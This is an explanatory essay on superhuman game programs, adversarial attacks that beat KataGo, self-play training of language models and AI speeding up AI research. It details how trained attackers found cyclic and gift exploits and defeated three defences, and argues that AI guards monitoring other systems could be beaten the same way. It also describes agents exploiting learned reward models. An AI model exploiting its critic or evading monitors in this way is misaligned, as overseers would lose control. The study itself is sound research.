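| Generals.io | Expansion, feints and surprise attacks on a mostly hidden map | Average Joe, 2026 | Beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18 |

Programs beat the best available people head to head at chess, Go, Stratego and Generals.io. Pluribus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat a group of strong professionals at poker, winning about five big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. AlphaStar and Cicero ranked high among human players, which is a weaker result than beating the best of them.

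Not all of these programs taught themselves. Engineers and chess masters supplied much of Deep Blue's knowledge by hand, AlphaGo and AlphaStar started by imitating human games, and Cicero learned to negotiate from messages between human players.

Fortune (2016) reported during AlphaGo's match with Lee that, until the program beat the European Go champion in 2015, experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away.

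DeepNash and Ataraxos achieved similar scores at Stratego against different opposition. DeepNash won 84% of its games against the top players it met on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. Ataraxos scored 85%, counting draws as half, against Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Sokota and colleagues gave Niemeijer good conditions for finding a weakness. They spread the 20 games over three weeks, told him that the program would not adapt to his play, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fee. An 85% score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points over the person most likely to be the best in the world. At the 2025 world championship, attendees won 2 of their 40 games against Ataraxos.

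The Generals.io program's results allow a check of the Elo formula against real games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report entering it on the game's public ladder for two months, where it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and topped all ten weekly standings. An earlier version of the paper, presented by Straka and Schmid at the machine-learning conference ICML under the same title, reported first place among over 5,000 players. When the researchers recomputed everyone's ratings with K = 10, the program led the next player by 154 points. Under the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of 71%, and the program won 74% and 64% of its games against the two highest-rated humans.

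The same data show how noisy a rating can be. With K = 40, a rating reflects only about the last ten games. At that setting, the program's lead was almost unchanged at 156 points, but the estimated chance that some other player deserved an equal rating rose from 0.3% to 25%.

It also lost 40 of 346 games to humans with ratings below 80, which would be odd for a chess program of similar standing. When information is hidden, even a program that plays well will occasionally lose this way. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for *Fog of War* chess, in which players see only part of the board. The paper gives an opening sequence after which any player, "no matter how weak", has some chance of beating Obscuro. The program takes a gamble there that is sound against a perfect opponent but needless against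 a poor one, because it aims for an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponent.

### Bluffing, bargaining and the price of a champion

DeepNash learned to bluff, which people once thought of as a human speciality. Perolat and colleagues describe a game in which it chased an opponent's Colonel with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the Marshal, the strongest. The human opponent believed the bluff, brought up a Spy to ambush the supposed Marshal, and lost the Spy. In another game DeepNash gave up two strong pieces to find out where the opponent's best ones were, estimated its chance of winning at 70% despite being behind in material, and won. Nobody programmed either tactic. Training rewarded only winning, and in a game with secret pieces, misleading the opponent and gaining information both help a player win.

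Self-play has mastered bargaining less thoroughly than bluffing, and the evidence on bargaining is thinner. In Diplomacy, seven players have partly overlapping interests, and an agreement is only as reliable as the other side's willingness to keep it. Cicero achieved a strong result, scoring more than twice the human average over 40 league games. But the league was not a contest against the world's best players, and Cicero depended on a large stock of human conversation.

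Costs have fallen, although not steadily. Pluribus's core strategy took about $150 of cloud computing in 2019, while DeepNash cost millions of dollars in 2022 and Ataraxos a few thousand in 2025. The final Generals.io program trained for seven days on four graphics chips and played its ladder games on a laptop. It did not use the pool of past versions or the extra rewards that an earlier program for the game had needed.

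This widens the range of people who can build a superhuman player. AlphaZero needed thousands of Google's own chips, whereas Ataraxos and the Generals.io program came mainly from university researchers. Sokota and colleagues also used the same techniques in other games, beating three two-time world champions at Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces a side, and setting new records at the cooperative card game Hanabi. They conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems, provided someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. For Generals.io, Straka and colleagues built one that plays over 40 million turns a second on a single chip.

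### Language models at the board

A Stratego program can only play Stratego, while a general language model can attempt any game that someone can describe in text. Language models' results are therefore better evidence of broad strategic ability, but the published ones are much less impressive than those of specialized programs.

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play one another. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported in February that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top Elo ratings at chess, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. They also led at Werewolf, in which players must work out from conversation who is lying, and Game Arena was adding poker. Because these ratings come from games between language models, they don't measure how a model would do against a club player, let alone the chess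 engine Stockfish, which examines millions of positions a second.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. Some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. Tuning a small model for chess improved it greatly, bringing it close to much larger reasoning models.

Language-model agents still lose partly because they break the rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a contest in which 76 teams submitted 944 such agents for games of bluffing, cooperation and betrayal. Illegal or malformed moves were a major obstacle, and the best entries tended to add structure around the model to keep it on track. In Secret Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, so many agents made errors that the rankings partly rewarded surviving other players' mistakes, which makes them a poor measure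 of skill at deception.

All of these tests used models older than those available at the end of 2026, and Kelly's comparison of two Gemini generations shows how quickly such results can become outdated. The tests are evidence that earlier language models played far below specialised programs, but they don't establish how well the newest models play.

A language model can help write a strong game-playing program even if it doesn't play well itself. The program list for Gomocup (2026), a tournament for five-in-a-row programs, includes VibeFive. Its developer had language models repeatedly revise the algorithm and tune its settings, alongside changes made by hand. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to algorithms that can learn many games. In both cases, language models help design the method itself, whereas people designed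 almost all of AlphaGo Zero's method.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program, trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it in a three-game match, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. This head start was worth about 17 points, according to a report in a Guangzhou newspaper, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours for each game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

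Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and took the match by winning the third by 11.5. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, Shin's chance of winning was 99% when the last game began. The match was close despite this large advantage, which is a good indication of how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin won by simplifying the board early and protecting the lead, which is how a weaker player should use a handicap.

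PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Shin may well be the first to do so in an official match, but another person beat KataGo years earlier after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Exploitability measures a player's strength by how much an opponent could gain by knowing the player's policy and choosing the best possible reply to it. If someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* explains that win rates can't replace this measure because a program may do well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their quirks and still be highly exploitable by an opponent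 outside the set.

Go is too large for anyone to calculate the best possible strategy against a Go program, but researchers can train an attacker and measure how much it wins. The program's exploitability is at least that high. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an attacker against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

Their attacker started from random play and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not inspect its internals. The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones, with more search, as it began to win.

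The first successful attack used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search by getting it to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules favoured the attacker. A sceptic could fairly say that the attack merely exploited a quirk of the rules. After the researchers added a hand-written restriction on passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

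They then trained a second attacker against the protected version, and it found a real weakness in KataGo's play. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Any competent person would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only when it is too late, often one move before the capture.

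At 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this cyclic attack. More search reduced its losses, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million simulations a move, which would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker loses to amateurs, yet under the Elo formula its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would place it more than 600 points above KataGo and make it by far the best Go player in history. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No ratings can represent such a circle, and a reader couldn't detect the problem from a rating list that left out the attacker.

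People could learn the attacker's method too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server and 6 in 9 against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Pelrine also beat the KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, a far better player than Pelrine, needed to receive a two-stone handicap.

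### Three defences

Training KataGo against the cyclic attack stopped the original attacker but not a retrained one. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the attack, even though KataGo used 4,096 simulations a move.

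In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three natural defences for Go programs and broke each one. Their modest target was a program that makes no losing blunder a person would avoid, and that an attacker with little computing power cannot beat reliably.

The first defence was KataGo's own, more than a year of further training on cyclic positions. A new cyclic attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move, and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. A second attacker found a new method, which the researchers named the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently expecting to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations,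 though more search defeats it fairly easily. After the developers added both attacks to KataGo's training, another cyclic attacker beat the resulting network in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker, but it did not learn to counter the general idea behind the attacks, which to a person looks simple and the same every time. The ninth attacker won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained against none of the intermediate versions and with less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, won 81% when KataGo used 512 simulations. It won only 4% at 4,096 simulations, so the repeated training did give KataGo some protection.

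The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it evaluates the safety of a group with a local rule that fails on big rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 simulations a move, but with 65,536 it lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker.

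| Target | Attack | Target's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
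| | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

With the network design ruled out, self-play is the most likely cause. Strong players seldom build these rings, so they seldom come up in training. When one does, the opponent is a copy that misjudges it in the same way and doesn't exploit the mistake. The error can go unpunished for millions of games.

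KataGo has improved since these tests. In July 2026, the project released its first official support for transformer networks, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks and planned to use for self-play. Better average play is no evidence that they resist the attack. The 2022 network was already far better than any human and still lost to the attack, which also beat the one transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested.

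### Whether people can count on blind spots

A system that plays at a superhuman level on average can still make errors that a beginner would avoid. This gives people some hope of beating a system that is better than they are at nearly everything in its field, but the Go results came under conditions that favoured the attackers. They could practise against a copy of KataGo for millions of games, and it kept playing the same way. Professionals had trained with KataGo since 2019 without noticing the weakness, and Pelrine could exploit it only after a machine had found it.

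Keeping a system private protects it less than one might expect, because someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. The cyclic attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. People have also used its strategy by hand against several other programs, including some that are not public.

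Go programs may be unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Programs that aim for an equilibrium, or that train against a varied population, may have fewer weaknesses. Niemeijer spent three weeks looking for one in Ataraxos and won a single game. But a person playing 20 games is a much weaker test than an attacker trained to find weaknesses. In experiments on another two-player game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that population methods made programs harder to exploit than ordinary training did, yet a trained exploiter eventually beat every one of them more than half the time.

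Tseng and colleagues argue instead that Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the program is vastly better than people and has trained against an opponent from the start. A language model accepts almost any text and does not surpass people by as much. If Go programs still have weaknesses after years of repairs, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a more general system has none.

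That matters most for proposals to use capable AI systems as guards that watch other systems or block attacks. A guard's accuracy on ordinary cases, like KataGo's record against professionals, is weak evidence of how it will perform against an adversary who can choose the case, try many times and keep whatever works. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack they already knew about took little computing. But in their arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, and a defender has to do both. Adding a second guard may not help much if it learned in the same way. Different teams built KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, yet all three programs fail to recognize the same ring of stones.

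## Self-generated training outside games

A program can learn Go by playing itself because the game has exact rules, is easy to repeat and ends in an indisputable result. Most important work lacks at least one of these features. A company can't repeat last year with a different product, and its managers may never agree on why sales fell. Researchers need substitutes for these features to build machines that surpass people outside games.

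### What a closed system needs

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind describes an agent that learns from data it helps to generate, inside a closed system that receives no outside input once it has started. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but cannot pass that judgement back in, so the agent has to learn from a proxy, such as a reward or an automatic critic.

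Schaul argues that such an agent can master any skill the observer wants if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative enough to learn from and stay aligned with what the observer wants, its experience must cover everything the observer cares about, and it must have enough memory and computing power. Bad feedback is especially hard to recover from because reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that earns a low reward but not the reward itself.

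| Condition | Go | Mathematics with a proof checker | Business strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The rules decide who won | The checker accepts or rejects each proof, but cannot tell whether the theorem is worth proving | Profit arrives late and depends partly on luck and rivals |
| Coverage | Self-play reaches most of the positions that matter | Requires a steady supply of varied statements of suitable difficulty | Records include only what companies have tried, and simulators only the reactions their makers thought of |
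| Capacity | Millions of games in days | Checking is cheap, though finding a long proof may not be | Each real trial takes months or years |

Go provides perfect feedback, but KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows that coverage can still fail. Business strategy is weak on all three. A company that tried a new strategy every three months would complete only 40 trials in ten years.

In Schaul's own example, an agent earns +1 for each new proof of a statement on a fixed list, provided a proof checker accepts it. The agent can also propose lemmas, smaller results that it can reuse later. The observer stops the system once the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

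Schaul acknowledges that a proof checker avoids most of the feedback problem. In 2024 he judged that no existing training method had feedback good enough for a closed system in ordinary language. Predicting the next word of human text gives no guidance beyond that text. Human raters know what they want, but a system that relies on them is not closed. Replacing them with an automatic model of their preferences closes the system, but the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

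### One copy sets the tasks and another solves them

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python as the judge. One language model both sets and solves the tasks:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it, after seeing some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system discards programs that crash, use risky packages or give a different output on a second run.
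3. The model then sees part of the task and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer. The solver earns 1 if it is right. The task-setter earns 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

The task-setter earns a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, but 0 if all eight succeed. The task-setter must therefore keep finding tasks that are hard but possible.

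The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the underlying model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code. The model practised only on code, but its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 out of 100. Its combined score for coding and mathematics was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A Llama model gained less, improving by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected problems.

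Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python. Two copies of a model become a Challenger, which writes questions, and a Solver, which answers each one several times. If s is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, the Challenger's reward is:

reward = min(s, 1 − s) − penalty for repetition

Before the penalty, the Challenger's reward is 0.5 if five of ten attempts agree and 0.1 if nine do. The Solver then trains on the new questions, treating its own most common answer to each as correct. The two copies take turns training while the other stays fixed.

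According to the *R-Zero* project page, a 4-billion-parameter model's overall average rose by 7.5 points in three rounds, with 7.2 of those points gained in the first. Questions from an untrained Challenger produced a gain of 3.7 points, so learning to ask better questions accounts for about half of the improvement.

### Copies that play text games

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), Cheng, Hu and colleagues used a word game for self-play, a method known as SPAG. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to make a defender say it by accident, but the attacker can't say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it. A program can decide the result by searching the text for the word. The secret words come from a vocabulary of 50,000, which keeps the topics varied.

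The models could not follow the rules reliably at first, so they began by imitating games that GPT-4 had played against itself. This imitation and some ordinary instruction data raised a LLaMA-2 model's average score from 49.2 to 51.2, and three rounds of self-play then raised it to 52.6. Cheng and colleagues wrote that language models were closer to their "AlphaGo Zero moment", but a gain of about 1.4 points from self-play is weak evidence for that.

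*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1. Because some roles are easier than others, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, the training subtracts the average result for each role and strengthens only play that did better than that average. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its reasoning scores fell.

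| Method | Base model | What decides the reward | Average on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python runs the code | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Agreement among the model's own answers | 27.1 → 34.6 |
| SPAG | LLaMA-2-7B | A search for the secret word | 49.2 → 52.6, including imitation |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | The rules of three games | 34.0 → 44.5 |

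The four averages come from different sets of tests, so they don't rank the methods.

Training on tic-tac-toe and poker surprisingly helps with mathematics, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because games teach habits of reasoning that carry over. In output from late in training, a separate language model detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

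Another explanation is that the models already had much of the ability, and training taught them to use it. Before training, the SPIRAL model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. A model that had already trained extensively on reasoning gained only 1.4 points from the same method. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three of the methods on a single base model that averaged 27.1. Absolute Zero raised the average to 33.6, SPIRAL to 34.2 and R-Zero to 34.6. If the gains depended mainly on what the models practised, programming puzzles, board games and invented questions would probably produce more varied results.

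### How the loop breaks down

Chess and Go programs can improve through millions of games, but language models often stop improving after a few rounds of training on tasks they generate, partly because the tasks become repetitive. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training even as new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds and differently worded questions needed the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may require the same calculation as one about cars and wheels, though they share almost no words.

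R-Zero's scores typically levelled off or fell after three rounds. Li and colleagues kept a memory of past questions and compared questions by the calculations they required instead of their wording. Their version reached an average mathematics score of 52.6, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. It kept improving for five rounds, which is still a short run compared with those of game programs.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the question-setter stagnated early, and that standard measures of variety didn't detect this. The paper's solution is to block part of the question-setter's vocabulary so that it can't keep repeating the same patterns. The reward can also cause problems. Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost always fails, which *SPICE* (2025) criticises for confusing difficulty with learning value.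 A long, tedious calculation, for example, may be difficult without teaching the model much. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues more generally that progress stalls when the generated data stop adding anything the model can learn.

Self-made feedback can also reinforce errors. If R-Zero's Solver answers a question correctly in three of ten attempts but makes the same mistake in five, the vote marks the mistake as correct, and training makes it more common. The Challenger also earns the highest possible reward for the question. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls this kind of failure "concept drift" and identifies it and the loss of variety as the reasons Absolute Zero and R-Zero tend to plateau or deteriorate.

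*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a mathematical condition for self-improvement. A system can expect to improve if the combined noise in its answers and judgements is small enough compared with the useful signal, though a system that fails this condition might still improve. A model that grades its own work tends to be as unreliable at judging answers as at producing them, and self-correction then usually stalls. The condition explains why checking answers with Python is more reliable than taking a vote. Chojecki's advice is to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator".

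Skill can also depend on a familiar opponent. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on negotiation won 62.7% of negotiation games against models trained on the other two games, but only 39.1% against Gemini. The poker specialist's win rate fell from 64.2% to 48.5%. Gemini may simply have been a better player, so these drops don't prove that the skills were brittle. The pattern reversed at Pig Dice, which none of the models had practised. Testing only against Gemini would have made the negotiation specialist look nearly unbeatable, because it won 98.6% of those games, but it won only 1.1% against the other specialists.

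Many of the repairs rely on outside input. SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that simply asking for varied tasks produced a few likely patterns, so it has the user specify a mix of subjects and task types. DiagEvo, the system in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), stays closer to self-play. It records the causes of the solver's repeated errors and targets new questions at them. But *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) treats fully self-driven improvement as an open problem, because language tasks often lack both a well-defined environment and a reliable automatic check.

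In their July survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Ren and colleagues see the same need for reliable evaluation in current agents. Some of these agents improve by changing the language model itself, and others by changing the prompts, memory and tools around it. Changes of the second kind are usually faster and easier to reverse, but the agent still needs a way to tell whether they have helped.

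### Mathematics with a proof checker

Formal mathematics comes closest to giving a language model the reliable, automatic feedback that AlphaZero got from Go. In a language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof, so a mistake earns no reward, however confident the model is. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses formal proof to make majority voting more reliable. It takes the most common answer among the model's attempts and gives it less weight if there is no formal proof to confirm it. On average, this beat the other methods tested that used no human-labelled answers.

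DeepMind's AlphaProof applied a version of the AlphaZero loop to the formal proof language Lean, with proofs in place of winning games. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. Getting a wide enough range of problems to train on took more work than getting feedback on the proofs. The system trained on formal versions of about a million problems written by people, and during the contest it practised on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself.

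Two years later, AI systems were writing far more important proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, along with Lean versions. Whether VP equals VNP, a question about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently, had been open since the late 1970s.

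These systems started as language models trained on human writing, so their success does not show that a model could have reached the same point through self-generated practice alone. But it does demonstrate how useful a reliable checker is, because people can trust a proof that no one has followed in full, as long as they have confirmed that the formal statement means what they think it means.

### Learning from experience

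David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believe that learning from human data will hold AI back. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, and users' feedback would help determine which measurements to use.

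Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems of this kind. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund that announced an investment in the company in April, describes the goal as agents that "discover new knowledge for themselves". In June, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported that the company had chosen Google's cloud service to build its "superlearners". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $5 billion by September and wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The valuation measures investors' confidence, which rests largely on Silver's record in games and mathematics, where his systems received excellent feedback.

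Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the page for a podcast with the two founders, reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. This is also an argument against much of the self-play described above. R-Zero may get better at using the knowledge it already has, but generating its own questions won't give it new information about the world.

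Contact with the world would greatly improve coverage, but it wouldn't settle what to reward. Chojecki contrasts Go, where the rules determine the result of every game without error, with open-ended domains that have no such rules, and argues that a stand-in score tends to drift away from the real goal as a system optimises it. A lower heart rate, for example, doesn't always mean better health. Real experience is also slow to gather. An agent that manages a company has to wait for customers to respond, and it can't use thousands of copies of itself to try different decisions in the same market.

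So far, the evidence supports Silver and Sutton on tasks whose results are quick and easy to check, and the sceptics on other tasks. Many jobs include both kinds. Nobody has a reliable score for a company's whole strategy, but the company can test its software and compare a sales forecast with next week's sales. A machine could surpass people at many of these checkable tasks without learning from its own practice what the company should be trying to achieve.

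Schaul proposes something similar for language. A system could practise many narrow games, each with a workable score, instead of relying on one score that captures everything. A "meta-critic" would decide which games are worth playing. This is easier than designing a perfect score, because the critic can see what the system learns from a game before deciding whether to keep it. But the critic's judgement has to be sound, and Schaul expects that people building a superhuman system would want to keep checking the critic rather than trust it to stay aligned.

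## AI systems that speed up AI research

Much of the work of building AI has results that can be checked quickly, such as whether a training run finishes, a rewritten program runs faster, or a new model scores higher on a fixed test. Language-model agents are well suited to such work, and by late 2026 they do a large part of the coding and experimenting behind new models. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go, but people remained responsible for improving its training method. An agent that finds a better training method helps produce a better agent, which may then find the next improvement sooner.

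### Who does each step

Researchers improve a model by repeating five steps. They propose a change, write the code, run the experiment, judge the result, and decide whether to keep the change. The table shows how people and agents divided this work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), and The Rundown AI's news article *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (November 2026).

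| Step | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | Suggest experiments, and sometimes contribute to important ideas | Choose the problems and set priorities |
| Write the code | Write most of it, more than 80% at Anthropic by May | Direct and review the work |
| Run the experiment | Launch and monitor runs, and find and fix faults | Decide whether to scale up or pause |
| Judge the result | Analyse data and review code | Decide which results to trust |
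| Keep the change | Repair and test it | Approve it, and decide whether to deploy the model |

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. People intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

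Agents can sometimes take on several steps at once. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the stage that turns a network trained on raw text into a usable assistant. OpenAI said Sol's work saved its researchers several weeks. Outsiders have little to check this claim against because OpenAI's 81-page safety document for the models does not mention Sol's contribution, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

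### A simple model of the feedback

Better AI speeds up research, but each discovery also uses up one of the easier ideas. A growth model of a kind that economists use for research puts both effects into one formula. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to A. Then:

growth rate of A = k × A^λ ÷ A^β = k × A^(λ − β)

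The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Each time capability doubles, the same effort produces growth that is slower by a factor of 2^β. The constant k sets the starting pace.

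If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, λ − β is 0.3. Each doubling of capability then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes 0.81 times as long. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, λ − β is −0.3 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
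| 0.3 | 0.81 years | 0.15 years | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 years | 6.5 years | 30.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. At 0.3, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years. Real growth has limits, so the formula must stop applying at some point, but capability could grow a great deal before then. At −0.3, capability still grows a thousandfold, but this takes a generation. Good's "intelligence explosion" therefore requires λ to be larger than β, and existing estimates are too uncertain to settle whether it is.

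The formula also leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, and better AI does not immediately produce more of it. Suppose research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so useful research effort depends on the square root of each. Doubling the labour with the same computing power then raises useful research effort by only 41%. In the first example, the square root halves the effective λ from 0.8 to 0.4. The difference falls from 0.3 to −0.1, so progress gradually slows instead of exploding.

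Experiments take time as well. If a training run lasts two months, agents that can read the results in a second still have to wait two months for them. The agents can run many experiments side by side, but this helps less when the design of one depends on the outcome of another. Better research might shorten the wait, for example by finding ways to learn the same thing from smaller and shorter experiments.

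Judgement is harder to put into the formula, because A treats capability as a single quantity. An agent may become ten times faster at coding without getting better at choosing what to build. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, even with infinitely fast agents. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

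### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

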